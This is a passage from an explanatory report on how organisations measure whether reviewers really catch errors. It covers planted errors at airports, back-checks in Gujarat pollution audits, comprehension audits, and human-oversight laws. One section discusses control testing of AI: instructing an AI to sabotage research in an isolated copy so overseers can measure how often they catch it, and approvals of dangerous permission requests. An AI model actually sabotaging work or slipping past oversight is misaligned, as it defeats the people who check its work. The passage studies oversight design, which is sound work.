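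To find out how realistic the images were, Riz à Porta and colleagues sampled 600 from a European airport where screeners caught 88 per cent of projected threats. Fifty-one screeners rated the images, with at least 12 rating each one. Their ratings suggest that 24 per cent of the airport's projected images had a visible flaw, such as a threat that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe. In 26 per cent the scenario was implausible, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would put it. Overall, 34 per cent had at least one of these problems.

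The figure was 65 per cent for threats projected onto loose items in a tray and 8 per cent for those in bags. Moving every threat into bags would make them more convincing, but Riz à Porta and colleagues advise against it because screeners might stop paying attention to trays.

They conclude that the hit rate probably overstates how well screeners detect real threats. If screeners caught every unrealistic image, an overall hit rate of 88 per cent means they caught about 82 per cent of the realistic ones. This correction is modest, but it assumes that the realistic images were as hard to detect as real threats, and screeners so rarely see a real bomb that they may not know what one looks like. The raters also knew that every image contained a threat and could ask the software to outline it, so they may have noticed flaws that they would miss at work.

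TIP is better supported as a way to compare screeners with one another. Riz à Porta and colleagues cite earlier evidence that screeners who do better on TIP also do better on a certification test of threat detection. The evidence that TIP improves screeners' performance is less direct. It rests partly on research showing that feedback improves motivation and performance in other tasks, and Riz à Porta and colleagues did not compare screeners who worked with and without TIP.

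A library of planted errors also needs maintenance. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) uses results from Threat Image Projection (TIP) to replace images that nearly all airport screeners catch and to reconsider those they often miss, in case they are unrealistically hard. These updates are sensible, but they make scores from different years hard to compare, because a falling hit rate could mean worse screeners or harder images. Keeping a small set of images unchanged would help, provided that screeners did not learn them.

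The description of TSA's methods comes from *Aviation Security*, a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The report also found that nearly 14 per cent of airports sent in no TIP results in the 2013 fiscal year. TSA blamed new X-ray machines on which TIP temporarily did not work, and older ones that could not send results automatically. TSA has since acted on GAO's (2016) recommendation that airports submit complete results.

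### Sending real people through the checkpoint

TIP tests only whether a screener can interpret an image. In a covert test, someone posing as a passenger tries to carry a prohibited item through the checkpoint. This also tests whether staff search the bag properly and follow procedures. TSA ran about 6,500 covert tests a year, and its own local staff led most of them.

In 2015 TSA hired a contractor to repeat the tests at 40 airports. Screeners did worse than they had in the local tests, so TSA officials concluded that the earlier pass rates had probably been too high. The results are classified, so the size of the gap is not public.

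Officials suspected that screeners had known about some of the local tests. Staff at seven of the ten airports that GAO contacted said it was difficult to find testers whom the screeners would not recognise. One small airport used new recruits and staff from other agencies. A familiar tester can reveal the test just as a visibly fake gun on an X-ray screen can, even if the object being carried is realistic.

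The gap narrowed over the next six months. TSA attributed this to better communication with the airport directors responsible for the local tests, but by then the directors also knew that someone was checking their figures.

Outside testers can be more lenient than an organisation's own staff. When TSA staff took over scoring annual certification tests from a contractor in 2010, the pass rate fell, and officials said the new scorers had been less flexible. An organisation that changes who runs a test should therefore expect a sudden change in the results and have both teams score some of the same cases.

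Covert tests and TIP can give very different results for the same job. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate as high as 95 per cent for baggage screeners. That is hard to reconcile with an 88 per cent hit rate on projected images unless the tests were very different. GAO later noted that covert tests by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general still found deficiencies in screeners' performance in 2017. A bank could combine the two approaches by planting many errors in its review queue and occasionally sending a fictional complaint through the entire process.

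### Why people miss rare defects

People are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7 per cent of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent did. Training does not remove the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that radiologists and TSA screeners are susceptible too.

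The usual explanation is a change in the criterion for reporting a target. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people searching for rarer targets become less willing to report one, so hits and false alarms both fall. They also decide more quickly that nothing is there and look at fewer objects. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* proposes instead that people disengage from the task when targets are rare. Both explanations could be partly right, but they suggest different remedies. Breaks might be more helpful for a reviewer whose mind wanders than for one who looks carefully but demands too much evidence.

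Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven remedies, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. The only one that increased the detection of rare targets was adding short bursts of searches in which targets were common and people received feedback. Slower responses did not help, which is another reason to doubt rules that impose a minimum review time. The bursts also increased false alarms, so they may have made people more willing to report a target without making them better at recognising one.

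Planted errors have a similar effect, because they make defects more common. This can be useful, but it changes the detection rate that the plants are supposed to measure. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* puts the frequency of breast cancer at three or four cases per 1,000 women screened in North America. If a clinic added 50 images with known cancers to 1,000 ordinary ones that included four cancers, about 5 per cent of the images (54 of 1,050) would show cancer, roughly 13 times the natural frequency. The radiologists would probably detect a larger share of cancers than usual, so the clinic would overestimate how well they do without plants.

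If an organisation plants errors at a steady rate all year, reviewers examine real defects under the same conditions as planted ones. If it plants heavily for one week and then stops, the results apply only to that week. Planting very rarely keeps conditions natural, but collecting enough results takes far longer.

Planted errors may also be a poor substitute for a second reviewer. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting images with known targets did not improve sensitivity over double screening. An organisation that only wants to catch more defects should compare the cost of planting errors with the cost of a second check. However, double screening alone does not provide a known set of errors to score reviewers against.

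### Planted errors in the review of AI work

Anthropic's study of permission requests was a planted-error test in which the testers approved most of the dangerous requests. Each session contained only one dangerous command, so the prevalence effect, the tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare, may have contributed to the low detection rate. Dangerous requests are probably even rarer in everyday use, which would make them harder to catch.

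*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader test for companies that use AI systems to help develop new ones. A company would instruct an AI system to undermine work in an isolated copy of its research environment, for instance by sabotaging an experiment. It would then report the percentage of attempts its oversight caught, overall and for each type of task. The result would measure the people and the monitoring software together, since either could catch an attempt.

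This is a proposal, and Chan and colleagues rate its feasibility as low to moderate because a convincing copy of a company's working environment is hard to build. They point out that the test would not show whether an AI system would attempt sabotage without being told to, and that companies with good results might publish selectively. A company could also score well by flagging almost everything, so the percentage caught would mean more if reported with the number of false alarms on ordinary work.

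Their paper also proposes tracking ordinary defects. A company would take random samples of AI-generated work and record what kind of review each item received and whether anyone found a defect during review, afterwards, or only once the work was in use. This method relies on real mistakes, but it misses any defect that nobody finds. Planted errors are all known in advance, but someone has to invent them, so they may not resemble real ones. If reviewers catch 90 per cent of planted errors while many serious defects surface after review, the planted errors are probably too easy.

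The same measures apply when the reviewer is an AI model. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) considers how a model that oversees another might respond to a long account of the steps behind a recommendation. The account could make errors more convincing, which would lower sensitivity. Or it could make the overseer more doubtful and shift the criterion, so that it rejects correct work more often. In the second case, the hit rate could rise even though the overseer had become no better at telling errors from correct work.

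Catching errors is also only one part of oversight. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, distinguish it from taking over when a system fails and from combining human and AI judgement so that together they outperform either alone. A reviewer could catch every planted error in a bank's letters and still be unable to handle the complaints if the software stopped working.

### Costs, trust and the wrong kind of plant

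The main burden of planted errors is the time they take. If a proper check takes eight minutes, checking 40 plants takes a reviewer more than five hours, and someone also has to write, hide and remove them. If 1 per cent of the queue were planted, a reviewer who checks 45 replies a day would need about 89 working days to encounter 40 plants. At 5 per cent it would take 18 days, but defects would be unnaturally common. A team of ten could collect 40 results in about nine days at the lower rate, which is a good reason to report scores for teams rather than individuals.

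Scores for individuals can also be unfair. If a bank requires reviewers to catch at least 80 per cent of 20 plants each month, a reviewer whose true detection rate is 85 per cent would fail about one month in six by chance. Punishing single mistakes would be worse, since even a reviewer who catches 90 per cent of defects has about a 65 per cent chance of missing at least one of ten plants.

Reviewers may resent plants as traps, especially if they discover them by accident. The organisation should tell everyone that plants exist, which reveals little because it does not identify any of them, and say what it will do with the scores. If a low score threatens someone's job, colleagues have a strong reason to warn one another, and the register of plants becomes as tempting as the inspection lists that KPMG obtained. Authors also need protection, so that a developer does not lose a colleague's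 respect over a planted bug that appeared under their name.

Even a secret, well-run test measures only how well reviewers catch the kinds of defects its designers thought to include. Reviewers who receive feedback on planted refund errors may get very good at checking refunds while overlooking a new kind of mistake in the software's reasoning. This is a particular risk with AI systems, because an updated model may make different errors from the model on which the planted errors were based. Designers can update the planted errors with real defects that escaped review, and back-check ordinary items for kinds of error that nobody has planted yet.

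## Choosing, paying and surprising the people who check

Planted errors measure whether a reviewer can find a defect. They are less useful when the reviewer has a reason not to report defects, for example because the client pays the fee and can hire someone else next year. The best evidence on how to change this incentive comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where economists and the regulator reformed the audit system for half of a group of factories and left it unchanged for the rest.

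### When factories chose their own auditors

Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Auditors visit in three seasons, measure pollutants in the wastewater and boiler emissions, and report to the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Each factory chose its auditor and paid the fee. Audit teams had to be recertified every two years, no firm could audit a factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could bar auditors who filed false reports.

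*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these safeguards had not worked. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit cost about 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study. Many auditors therefore could not have taken all the readings they reported. An overseer can detect this without visiting a factory by comparing fees with costs, much as they can detect rushed reviews by comparing the number of approvals with the hours reviewers had.

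### What the experiment changed

The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. Duflo and colleagues chose about half of them at random for a reformed audit in 2009 and 2010. It had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee, set at 45,000 rupees in the first year.
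- Engineering colleges back-checked a random 20 per cent of the readings by returning without warning, typically about ten days later, and measuring the same pollutants at the same places.
- In the second year only, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

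Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked some factories under the old system, without telling the auditors that this might happen. This made it possible to compare reported pollution with actual pollution under both systems. For particulates, a form of air pollution, the table shows the share of readings just under the legal limit (75 to 100 per cent of it).

| | Auditors' readings | Back-checks |
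| --- | --- | --- |
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| Reformed system | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 per cent of factories met the particulate limit, but 59 per cent of the back-check readings exceeded it. The auditors' readings bunched just under the limit, and the back-check readings did not. If the bunching had occurred because factories cleaned their emissions only as much as the law required, it would have appeared in the back-checks too.

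Across all pollutants, about 29 per cent of readings under the old system falsely showed that a factory was within the limit. The reform reduced this by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. Many audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the share of readings that the same firm reported as compliant was 18 percentage points lower at factories under the new system. So the reform changed how firms behaved, and did not just replace dishonest firms with honest ones.

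About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed factories than at the comparison factories. Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest factories. A few extremely dirty comparison factories account for part of the gap, and limiting the influence of the top 1 per cent of readings roughly halves the gap. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

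The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern, since a factory slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. The regulator ordered or threatened closure, or cut off utilities, in more than 70 per cent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

Pollution fell under the new system, but auditors reported about 68 per cent of readings as compliant, compared with 83 per cent under the old one. Anyone who judged the reform by its reported compliance rate would have thought it a failure. An organisation that makes its checks more honest should expect its figures to get worse at first, and should warn the board before they do.

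### Which parts made the difference

Random assignment, central payment and back-checks started together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the three measures depend on one another. If factories still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still help an auditor win work, even with back-checks. Without back-checks, auditors could collect a higher fee without doing more work, and a factory could still bribe a randomly assigned auditor.

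Accuracy bonuses began at the start of the second year, a year after the other reforms, which provides some separate evidence of their effect. Reported pollution at the reformed factories jumped at that point by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the others. But eligibility for the bonuses wasn't random, and the mix of audit firms also changed that year, so something else could have caused part of the jump.

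The evidence for back-checks alone is weaker still. Audit firms that the colleges had recently back-checked became more accurate at factories under the old system, perhaps because they realised that someone might check those readings too. Duflo and colleagues call this tentative. They can more confidently rule out that more money alone made auditors honest, since the same firms behaved differently at the two groups of factories.

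The reform left some gaps. Under either system, about three in ten factories filed no audit each year, and the dirtiest may have been the most likely not to file. The accuracy formula also averaged differences across pollutants, so an auditor who reported one too high and another too low could look accurate. Duflo and colleagues warn that, over more than two years, the colleges might start colluding with the auditors they checked.

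J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports that the regulator changed its rules in 2015 to require random assignment of auditors. The new rules cited the experiment, according to 3ie, one of the study's funders. The change suggests that the regulator considered random assignment practical, but it is not evidence that random assignment works without the other parts.

### Back-checks in an ordinary review process

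The bank that reviews software-drafted replies could use back-checks to estimate what share of real defects its reviewers catch. Suppose its reviewers stop 30 defective replies out of 1,000 and approve the other 970. A second reviewer then checks a random sample of 200 approved replies and finds four defective, or 2 per cent. That rate implies that about 19 of the 970 are defective, so the first reviewers caught about 30 of 49 defective replies, or 61 per cent.

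This estimate is rough, because four defects in 200 are compatible with a true defect rate of about 0.8 to 5 per cent, and so with a detection rate between 38 and 80 per cent. It also assumes that the second reviewer misses nothing. If they catch only 80 per cent of the remaining defects, the best estimate falls to 55 per cent. The second reviewer should not know what the first one decided, and nobody should penalise them for finding many defects.

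Back-checks can also deter false sign-offs. At Gujarat's rate of 20 per cent, back-checks have an 89 per cent chance of covering at least one of ten falsified readings. At 5 per cent, the chance is 40 per cent. A single false record is harder to deter. If a back-check always exposes it and the person is risk-neutral, a 20 per cent rate deters them only when the penalty is more than five times the gain. A cheaper programme with fewer back-checks needs larger penalties, which may be unfair to a first reviewer who made an honest mistake.

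### Random selection and short notice

Gujarat's auditors knew how likely a back-check was, but not when one would come. They arranged the dates of their own visits in advance, so a factory could run its filters for the day and switch them off afterwards. An unannounced back-check would then find more pollution and make an honest auditor look inaccurate. The first check should therefore also be unannounced wherever the people being inspected can change what the checker sees.

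Random checks find few defects when most items are sound. If 1 per cent of the bank's replies are defective, 100 random back-checks will find one defect on average. If replies above a certain refund amount are five times as likely as average to be defective, 100 checks of those replies would find five. But once reviewers learn the rule, they can take care with large refunds and approve the rest unread. Only the random checks can show whether they are doing this, so the bank should keep some even if it targets most of its checks.

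Short notice limits what people can do once they learn that their work is in the sample. The bank can go further and draw the sample only after the reviewers have finished and the files are locked. Then there is no list to leak in advance, as one did before inspections of KPMG.

### Keeping the weights secret

An organisation can also hide how much each measure will count. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, trace this idea to Jeremy Bentham, who in 1830 wanted civil service candidates not to know which part of the syllabus an exam would cover. They also describe the opposite case, in which *U.S. News* published the exact weights behind its ranking of American law schools. Some schools cut their full-time student numbers to raise median test scores or created jobs for their own graduates to improve employment figures.

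Their model extends Holmstrom and Milgrom's. An employee divides effort between two tasks and finds one easier, but the employer does not know which one. The employer wants a balance of the two and can measure each with some error. If the employer announces fixed weights for the two measures, the employee does too much of the easier task. Offering a choice of contracts does not solve this, because no set of transparent contracts in the model gets both kinds of employee to work on both tasks.

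The alternative is to announce two possible pay formulas and choose between them at random. Suppose a bank reviewer has ten hours to divide between checking refund amounts and checking whether replies answer the complaint. One formula pays £3 an hour for checking refunds and £1 an hour for checking answers, and the other reverses the rates. A reviewer who spends all ten hours on refunds earns either £30 or £10, while one who splits the time equally earns £20 under both formulas. The average is the same, so a reviewer who dislikes risk has a reason to split the time.

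This protection costs money, because the employer must pay people more to accept an uncertain income. Ederer and colleagues prove that some transparent contract is better than secret weights if the employee has no private knowledge of which task is easier for them, if the employee does not dislike risk enough to work on both tasks, or if the employer does not value balance enough. Secret weights can beat every transparent contract when, for example, the employee only slightly prefers one task, or when the employee strongly dislikes risk and the measures are accurate.

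The result is theoretical and covers a narrower problem than most oversight metrics have. It requires both tasks to be measurable, so hiding the weights would not help a bank that counts recorded reviews but cannot measure the examination itself. Hiding them also would not stop somebody from faking both measures. The approach is more promising where an organisation already scores reviewers on several kinds of planted error and does not want them to concentrate on one.

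People who may lose pay or a licence have a strong claim to know what they are being judged on. Otherwise they cannot improve or appeal, and a manager could choose the criteria afterwards to favour a friend. The law sometimes recognises similar concerns. US courts can strike down a criminal law so vague that ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids. EU data protection law lets people subject to certain fully automated decisions ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. This could affect an employer that scores its reviewers by software.

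Ederer and colleagues cite legal scholars who argue that loose standards in tax and contract law are harder to game than precise rules. In their own model, the employee knows both pay formulas and the odds of each, but not which one has been drawn. An organisation can likewise stay unpredictable while publishing every criterion and the range of possible weights, by having someone independent draw the weights and revealing the result afterwards. That answers most of the objection about notice, but two people who did equally good work may still be paid differently because of the draw.

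### Questioning people about AI-assisted research

Back-checks examine the work, but someone can approve sound work without understanding it. Bodkin and colleagues propose *comprehension audits* for companies that use AI systems to help develop new ones. Independent auditors would question the people responsible for an experiment or a system change, who would have to explain it themselves. They could use AI to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or write their answers.

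The auditors would first study the work without telling the team. They would then call a meeting of up to about 90 minutes, with too little notice for the team to learn what it did not already know. At least one person present would have to answer adequately on each important aspect of the work. The team would need to understand the design, code and process thoroughly and be familiar with the results. Nobody would have to explain why a model behaves as it does when no one in the field knows.

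If the team failed, the company would have to pause the release of anything that depended on the work, including for internal use, until the team fixed the problem. After repeated failures, the whole unit could lose its permission to release. The work would also go on hold if a meeting did not take place in time, so a team could not avoid a pause by being too busy to meet.

An invented example in the paper shows how such an audit might find a problem that full review coverage would not reveal. Reviewers have looked at every pull request for a program that ranks experimental runs, and the team's lead explains its design well. The lead also says that the program leaves out runs that stop early. When the auditor asks to see where, a colleague finds that the program instead fills in their missing results with average scores, and nobody knows whether a bad run has already ranked first.

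### How many audits are enough?

If a share *f* of contributions would fail and auditors choose *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one failure is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. Bodkin and colleagues use this to work out how many audits are needed:

| Share that would fail | 50% chance of finding a failure | 90% chance | 99% chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 14 audits | 45 audits | 90 audits |
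| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

With 17 audits and a failure rate of 25 per cent, the chance of finding at least one failure is 1 − 0.75¹⁷, or more than 99 per cent. This assumes that the audits fail independently. Failures may cluster in certain teams, but this matters little if the auditors draw each contribution at random from a large pool. However, auditors may be tempted to examine several contributions from the same team, because learning about a new team takes time. Suppose a quarter of teams would fail every audit and the rest would pass. If all 17 audits came from four teams, the chance of finding a failure would be only 68 per cent.

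The 25 per cent is also the share that would fail the audit, which may be lower than the share that nobody understands. If half of the teams that do not understand their work can talk their way through the meeting, a true rate of 25 per cent produces a failure rate of 12.5 per cent, and the company would need 35 audits for a 99 per cent chance of finding a failure.

Finding one failure does not show that the problem is widespread. Even if only 5 per cent of contributions would fail an audit, 17 audits would have a 58 per cent chance of finding at least one failure. The auditors would need to check many more contributions to tell an isolated lapse from a general decline.

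### Cramming, captured auditors and competition

Bodkin and colleagues expect short notice and unscripted follow-up questions to make cramming difficult. They would also mark down understanding that the team acquired only after approving the work. This rule would be hard to enforce, because an engineer who studied the code the night before the audit may sound like one who understood it before approving it. Auditors could look for notes from the time, but a team penalized for missing notes could have an AI tool write them routinely. A team could also appoint one person to learn the answers for everything it produces.

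Still, cramming for this test does less harm than keeping a file open to fake a long review, because the person who crams ends up understanding the work. If any contribution might be chosen, the safest preparation is to understand all of them. But understanding gained after approval comes too late to stop a defect that has already spread into other work.

Bodkin and colleagues' answer to captured auditors is less convincing. They suggest rotating outside auditors whom the company does not choose, and adding a review board. The Gujarat results support not letting the company choose, but Gujarat had a pool of audit firms, 18 of which worked at the reformed factories in the first year. There are few leading AI companies and few qualified auditors, who often depend on those companies for access. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that this puts the auditors' independence in doubt. With rotation,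 each new auditor would also need weeks to learn how the company works. One partial remedy would be a back-check in which a second auditor grades a recording of the meeting without seeing the first grade.

Competition could weaken the rules even if the auditors were honest. A company that pauses while its rivals continue has a reason to call more of its failures "noncritical", which can turn them into conditional passes. The proposal would put the thresholds in the company's own safety framework and have its managers enforce the pauses. It relies on transparency and on companies' interest in understanding their own systems, but Bodkin and colleagues concede that outside mandates on all competing companies would be the strongest protection. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to give independent evaluators access, but neither promise includes testing what staff understand.

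No company has tried comprehension audits. Bodkin and colleagues propose a pilot of 22 audits over about three months, in which failures would not stop any releases. If the auditors found few gaps, the pilot could not show whether staff understood their work or the audits were too weak to find the gaps. A company could check by secretly including a few people who had not worked on the contribution being audited and had only a day to study it. If auditors passed them as often as the real contributors, the audit would not be measuring what it was meant to measure.

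### What each design costs

| Design | Main cost | Gaming it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random assignment and central payment | An outside body to assign auditors and collect fees | Bribes, careless work and refusing to be audited |
| Random back-checks | Repeating part of the work | Collusion between the two checkers |
| Pay for accuracy | Bonuses, and enough back-checks to measure accuracy | Errors that cancel out in the formula |
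| Surprise selection | Disruption, and checks on many sound items | Leaks and guesses about who is next |
| Secret weights | Higher pay for uncertainty, and disputes | Faking everything that might count |
| Comprehension audits | About 45 auditor hours and 7 staff hours each, on the pilot's estimates | Cramming, an appointed explainer and lenient grading |

Duflo and colleagues put the gross cost of the Gujarat reform at about $1,300 per factory and the benefit from lower pollution at about $7,300. They describe both figures as tentative, and the cost leaves out some of what the factories spent on reducing pollution. A bank has no comparable estimate of what a wrong letter costs its customers, but it can calculate the cost of back-checks from the time they take. At eight minutes each, 200 back-checks would take about 27 hours.

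Having software assign replies to reviewers at random is one of these changes, and it would cost the bank almost nothing. A team manager whose appraisal depends on review coverage should not decide who reviews which replies, because the manager could send the queue to whoever approves fastest. Random assignment would not make a careless reviewer read the replies, so the bank should probably spend its first 27 hours on back-checks.

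## Writing an oversight requirement that a signature alone cannot meet

Anyone who writes a rule on human oversight must decide what counts as proof of compliance. Many laws require human involvement to be "meaningful" or overseers to be competent, and organisations usually try to prove this with records they already keep. If a recorded approval is enough, the rule has the same weakness as a coverage target.

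### Laws that apply only when no person takes part

With some exceptions, Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's main data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company can avoid the article's restriction by involving a person in the decision, which gives it a reason to appoint a reviewer who does very little.

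In guidelines adopted in 2018, European data protection authorities warned that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement" (quoted in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, a guide from the Spanish authority, AEPD). If someone routinely applies the software's results without actually influencing the outcome, the decision still counts as solely automated. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. PANELFIT, a set of data protection guidelines for researchers, notes that this includes any further information from the person affected.

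AEPD turns these standards into questions an inspector could investigate: whether the reviewer can change the outcome before it takes effect, whether they understand the system's limits, and whether disagreeing with the system would harm them. It also gives the example of a reviewer who must check 100 hundred-page reports a day, or about 21 pages a minute. As with GMAC's 400 documents a day, nobody could review that much properly.

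It is harder to establish that reviewers actually influence decisions. Abu Dhabi Global Market, a financial free zone, advises organisations to track how often and why reviewers accept or reject an AI system's output, and to flag those who routinely agree. But reviewers may agree because the system is usually right, and a reviewer who fears being flagged can reject a few harmless items.

A better test is to have reviewers decide a random sample of cases before they see the software's answer. The EDPS recommends that auditors consider this order of work because it can reduce *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on automated output. It also leaves a record of what the reviewer would have decided alone. If reviewers initially disagree with the software in 10 per cent of cases but adopt its answer in nearly all of those cases once they see it, the software is changing their minds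 much more often than they are overruling it. Those changes may be improvements, so somebody still has to check which answers were right.

A review can also come too late. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA, a German company that produces credit scores. Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, explains that generating a score automatically is itself an automated decision if the score is decisive in another company's decision. A bank employee's signature on the refusal letter therefore does not necessarily take the score outside Article 22 of the GDPR.

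Article 22 of the GDPR may change under amendments proposed by the European Commission. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, objected in *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026) that they would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. In *The Digital Omnibus*, EDRi later reported that a draft compromise between member states had dropped this change. The member states agreed a negotiating position in October 2026, but The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that talks with the European Parliament had to wait for the Parliament's position. The existing wording applies until an amendment takes effect.

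The UK has already rewritten its version in the Data (Use and Access) Act, which became law in June 2025. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it. The Act also gives organisations more freedom to automate decisions, provided that people can challenge them and ask for human intervention. A company therefore has less use for a token reviewer, because it can often automate openly, though it could still claim human involvement to avoid those safeguards. The UK regulator put its guidance under review when the Act passed. ICO's *What if Article 22 doesn’t apply to our processing?*, which predates that review, points out that an organisation that involves a person must still follow the rest of data protection law.

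California's regulations on automated decisions, finalised in 2025, are more specific about the reviewer. They apply when technology replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making in significant decisions, such as those about jobs or loans, and businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The technology does not count as a replacement if a person knows how to interpret its output, analyses it together with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. These conditions are useful, but a business might try to prove them with a training certificate, a list of opened documents and a job description, none of which would show that the reviewer can recognise a wrong output.

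### Laws that make oversight a duty

The EU AI Act differs in making human oversight of a high-risk system a duty, not a way to avoid one. Article 14 requires developers to design such systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, the purpose is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Article 26, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 26*, requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

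Neither duty applied to high-risk systems at the end of 2026. The National Law Review reports that an amendment that entered into force in July postponed their start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, education and credit assessment. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, they now start on 2 August 2028.

The word "effectively" could support a demanding test, but organisations may offer evidence that falls well short of it. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article for privacy professionals, reports that teams tend to offer an organisational chart as evidence of human oversight. A chart can show who has formal authority, but not whether that person has ever stopped the system or had time to examine it.

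Article 14 also requires developers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. A developer might respond by putting a warning on the screen, and an inspector would then have trouble showing that the overseer was unaware of the bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act* discusses this enforcement problem and argues that the Act, by focusing on developers, does not adequately address how design and context cause the bias. An employer who expects hundreds of approvals a day may undo any benefit of the warning.

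The Act is more precise about certain biometric identifications, such as matching a face to a database. Two people must separately verify the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions in areas such as law enforcement and migration. *EU AI Act human oversight* stresses that a countersignature is not enough. If each person wrongly confirms 10 per cent of false matches and their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only 1 per cent. If the second person copies the first, the figure stays at 10 per cent. Even people who never confer may make the same mistake when two faces look alike, so the real figure is probably between the two.

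Arizona's HB 2175, which took effect in July 2026, deals with insurance denials like Cigna's. A medical director must individually review a denial based on medical necessity, exercise independent medical judgement and not rely solely on someone else's recommendation. Signing 50 denials in ten seconds would plainly not meet this requirement, but a doctor who opens every file for a minute and then accepts the software's answer would be much harder to catch.

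The last column below lists suggested evidence that would be harder to produce without a real review. These suggestions go beyond what the laws specify.

| Rule | What it requires | Evidence that is easy to produce | Stronger evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR Article 22 guidelines | Actual influence on the result | A log of approvals | Decisions recorded before and after seeing the software's answer |
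| California's regulations | Understanding, analysis and authority | A certificate and a job description | Correct decisions in cases where the software is known to be wrong |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Competence, training, authority and support | An organisational chart | Cases where overseers stopped the system, and how managers responded |
| AI Act, biometric matches | Separate verification by two people | Two signatures | Proof that neither person could see the other's answer |
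| Arizona HB 2175 | Individual review and independent judgement | A doctor's signature on each denial | Access logs and a blind second review of some denials |

### Can a reviewer make a bad system acceptable?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies. Some restricted fully automated decisions, some emphasised that officials could depart from an algorithm's advice, and some required meaningful human input. Green argues that many of these rules rest on a mistake, because research suggests that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight expected of them. He concludes that the policies offer false reassurance, which lets governments adopt flawed or controversial algorithms without fixing them.

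An oversight requirement that fails may be worse than none if officials would otherwise have rejected the system. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, shows how reliance on weak oversight can arise. According to the EDPS, Watson's providers counted on doctors to catch unsafe recommendations, although many doctors lacked the time or the understanding of the system to challenge them.

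Before an agency could use an algorithm, Green would require it to justify doing so and produce evidence that the planned form of oversight works. The public could then review the proposal, and the agency would need approval to go ahead.

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, coined the term *moral crumple zone* for a person, such as a supervisor, who is blamed for the failure of a system they had little control over. The term refers to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In a passage that EDPS quotes, Elish writes that a moral crumple zone protects the technological system "at the expense of the nearest human operator".

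One example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver was watching a television programme on her phone. US accident investigators criticised her distraction, but also found that Uber had not done enough to ensure that its drivers supervised the car. Prosecutors brought no criminal charges against Uber but charged the driver, who eventually pleaded guilty to endangerment. The case also shows a limit of Elish's idea, because a supervisor can be negligent even when the job was badly designed.

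A rule that requires a named person's signature could make this problem worse, because investigators can then blame the person who signed. GMAC's Jeffrey Stephan became the person most publicly associated with robo-signing, although he had not set his own workload. But removing names would make mistakes harder to trace, so it is better to keep them and state separately what the organisation is responsible for.

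### Conditions for effective oversight

One reply to Green is that people can oversee some systems under the right conditions. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), Sterz, Baum and colleagues say overseers need the power to affect what the system does, access to relevant information, enough self-control to act on their judgement, and intentions that fit the role. EDPS adopts these four conditions but changes the third slightly to agency, meaning that the operator must be able to override the system when appropriate.

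From 2014 to 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined how much support they received. EDPS notes that advisers could formally override the result, but had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. Anyone who read only the advisers' job descriptions would have thought they had the authority to intervene.

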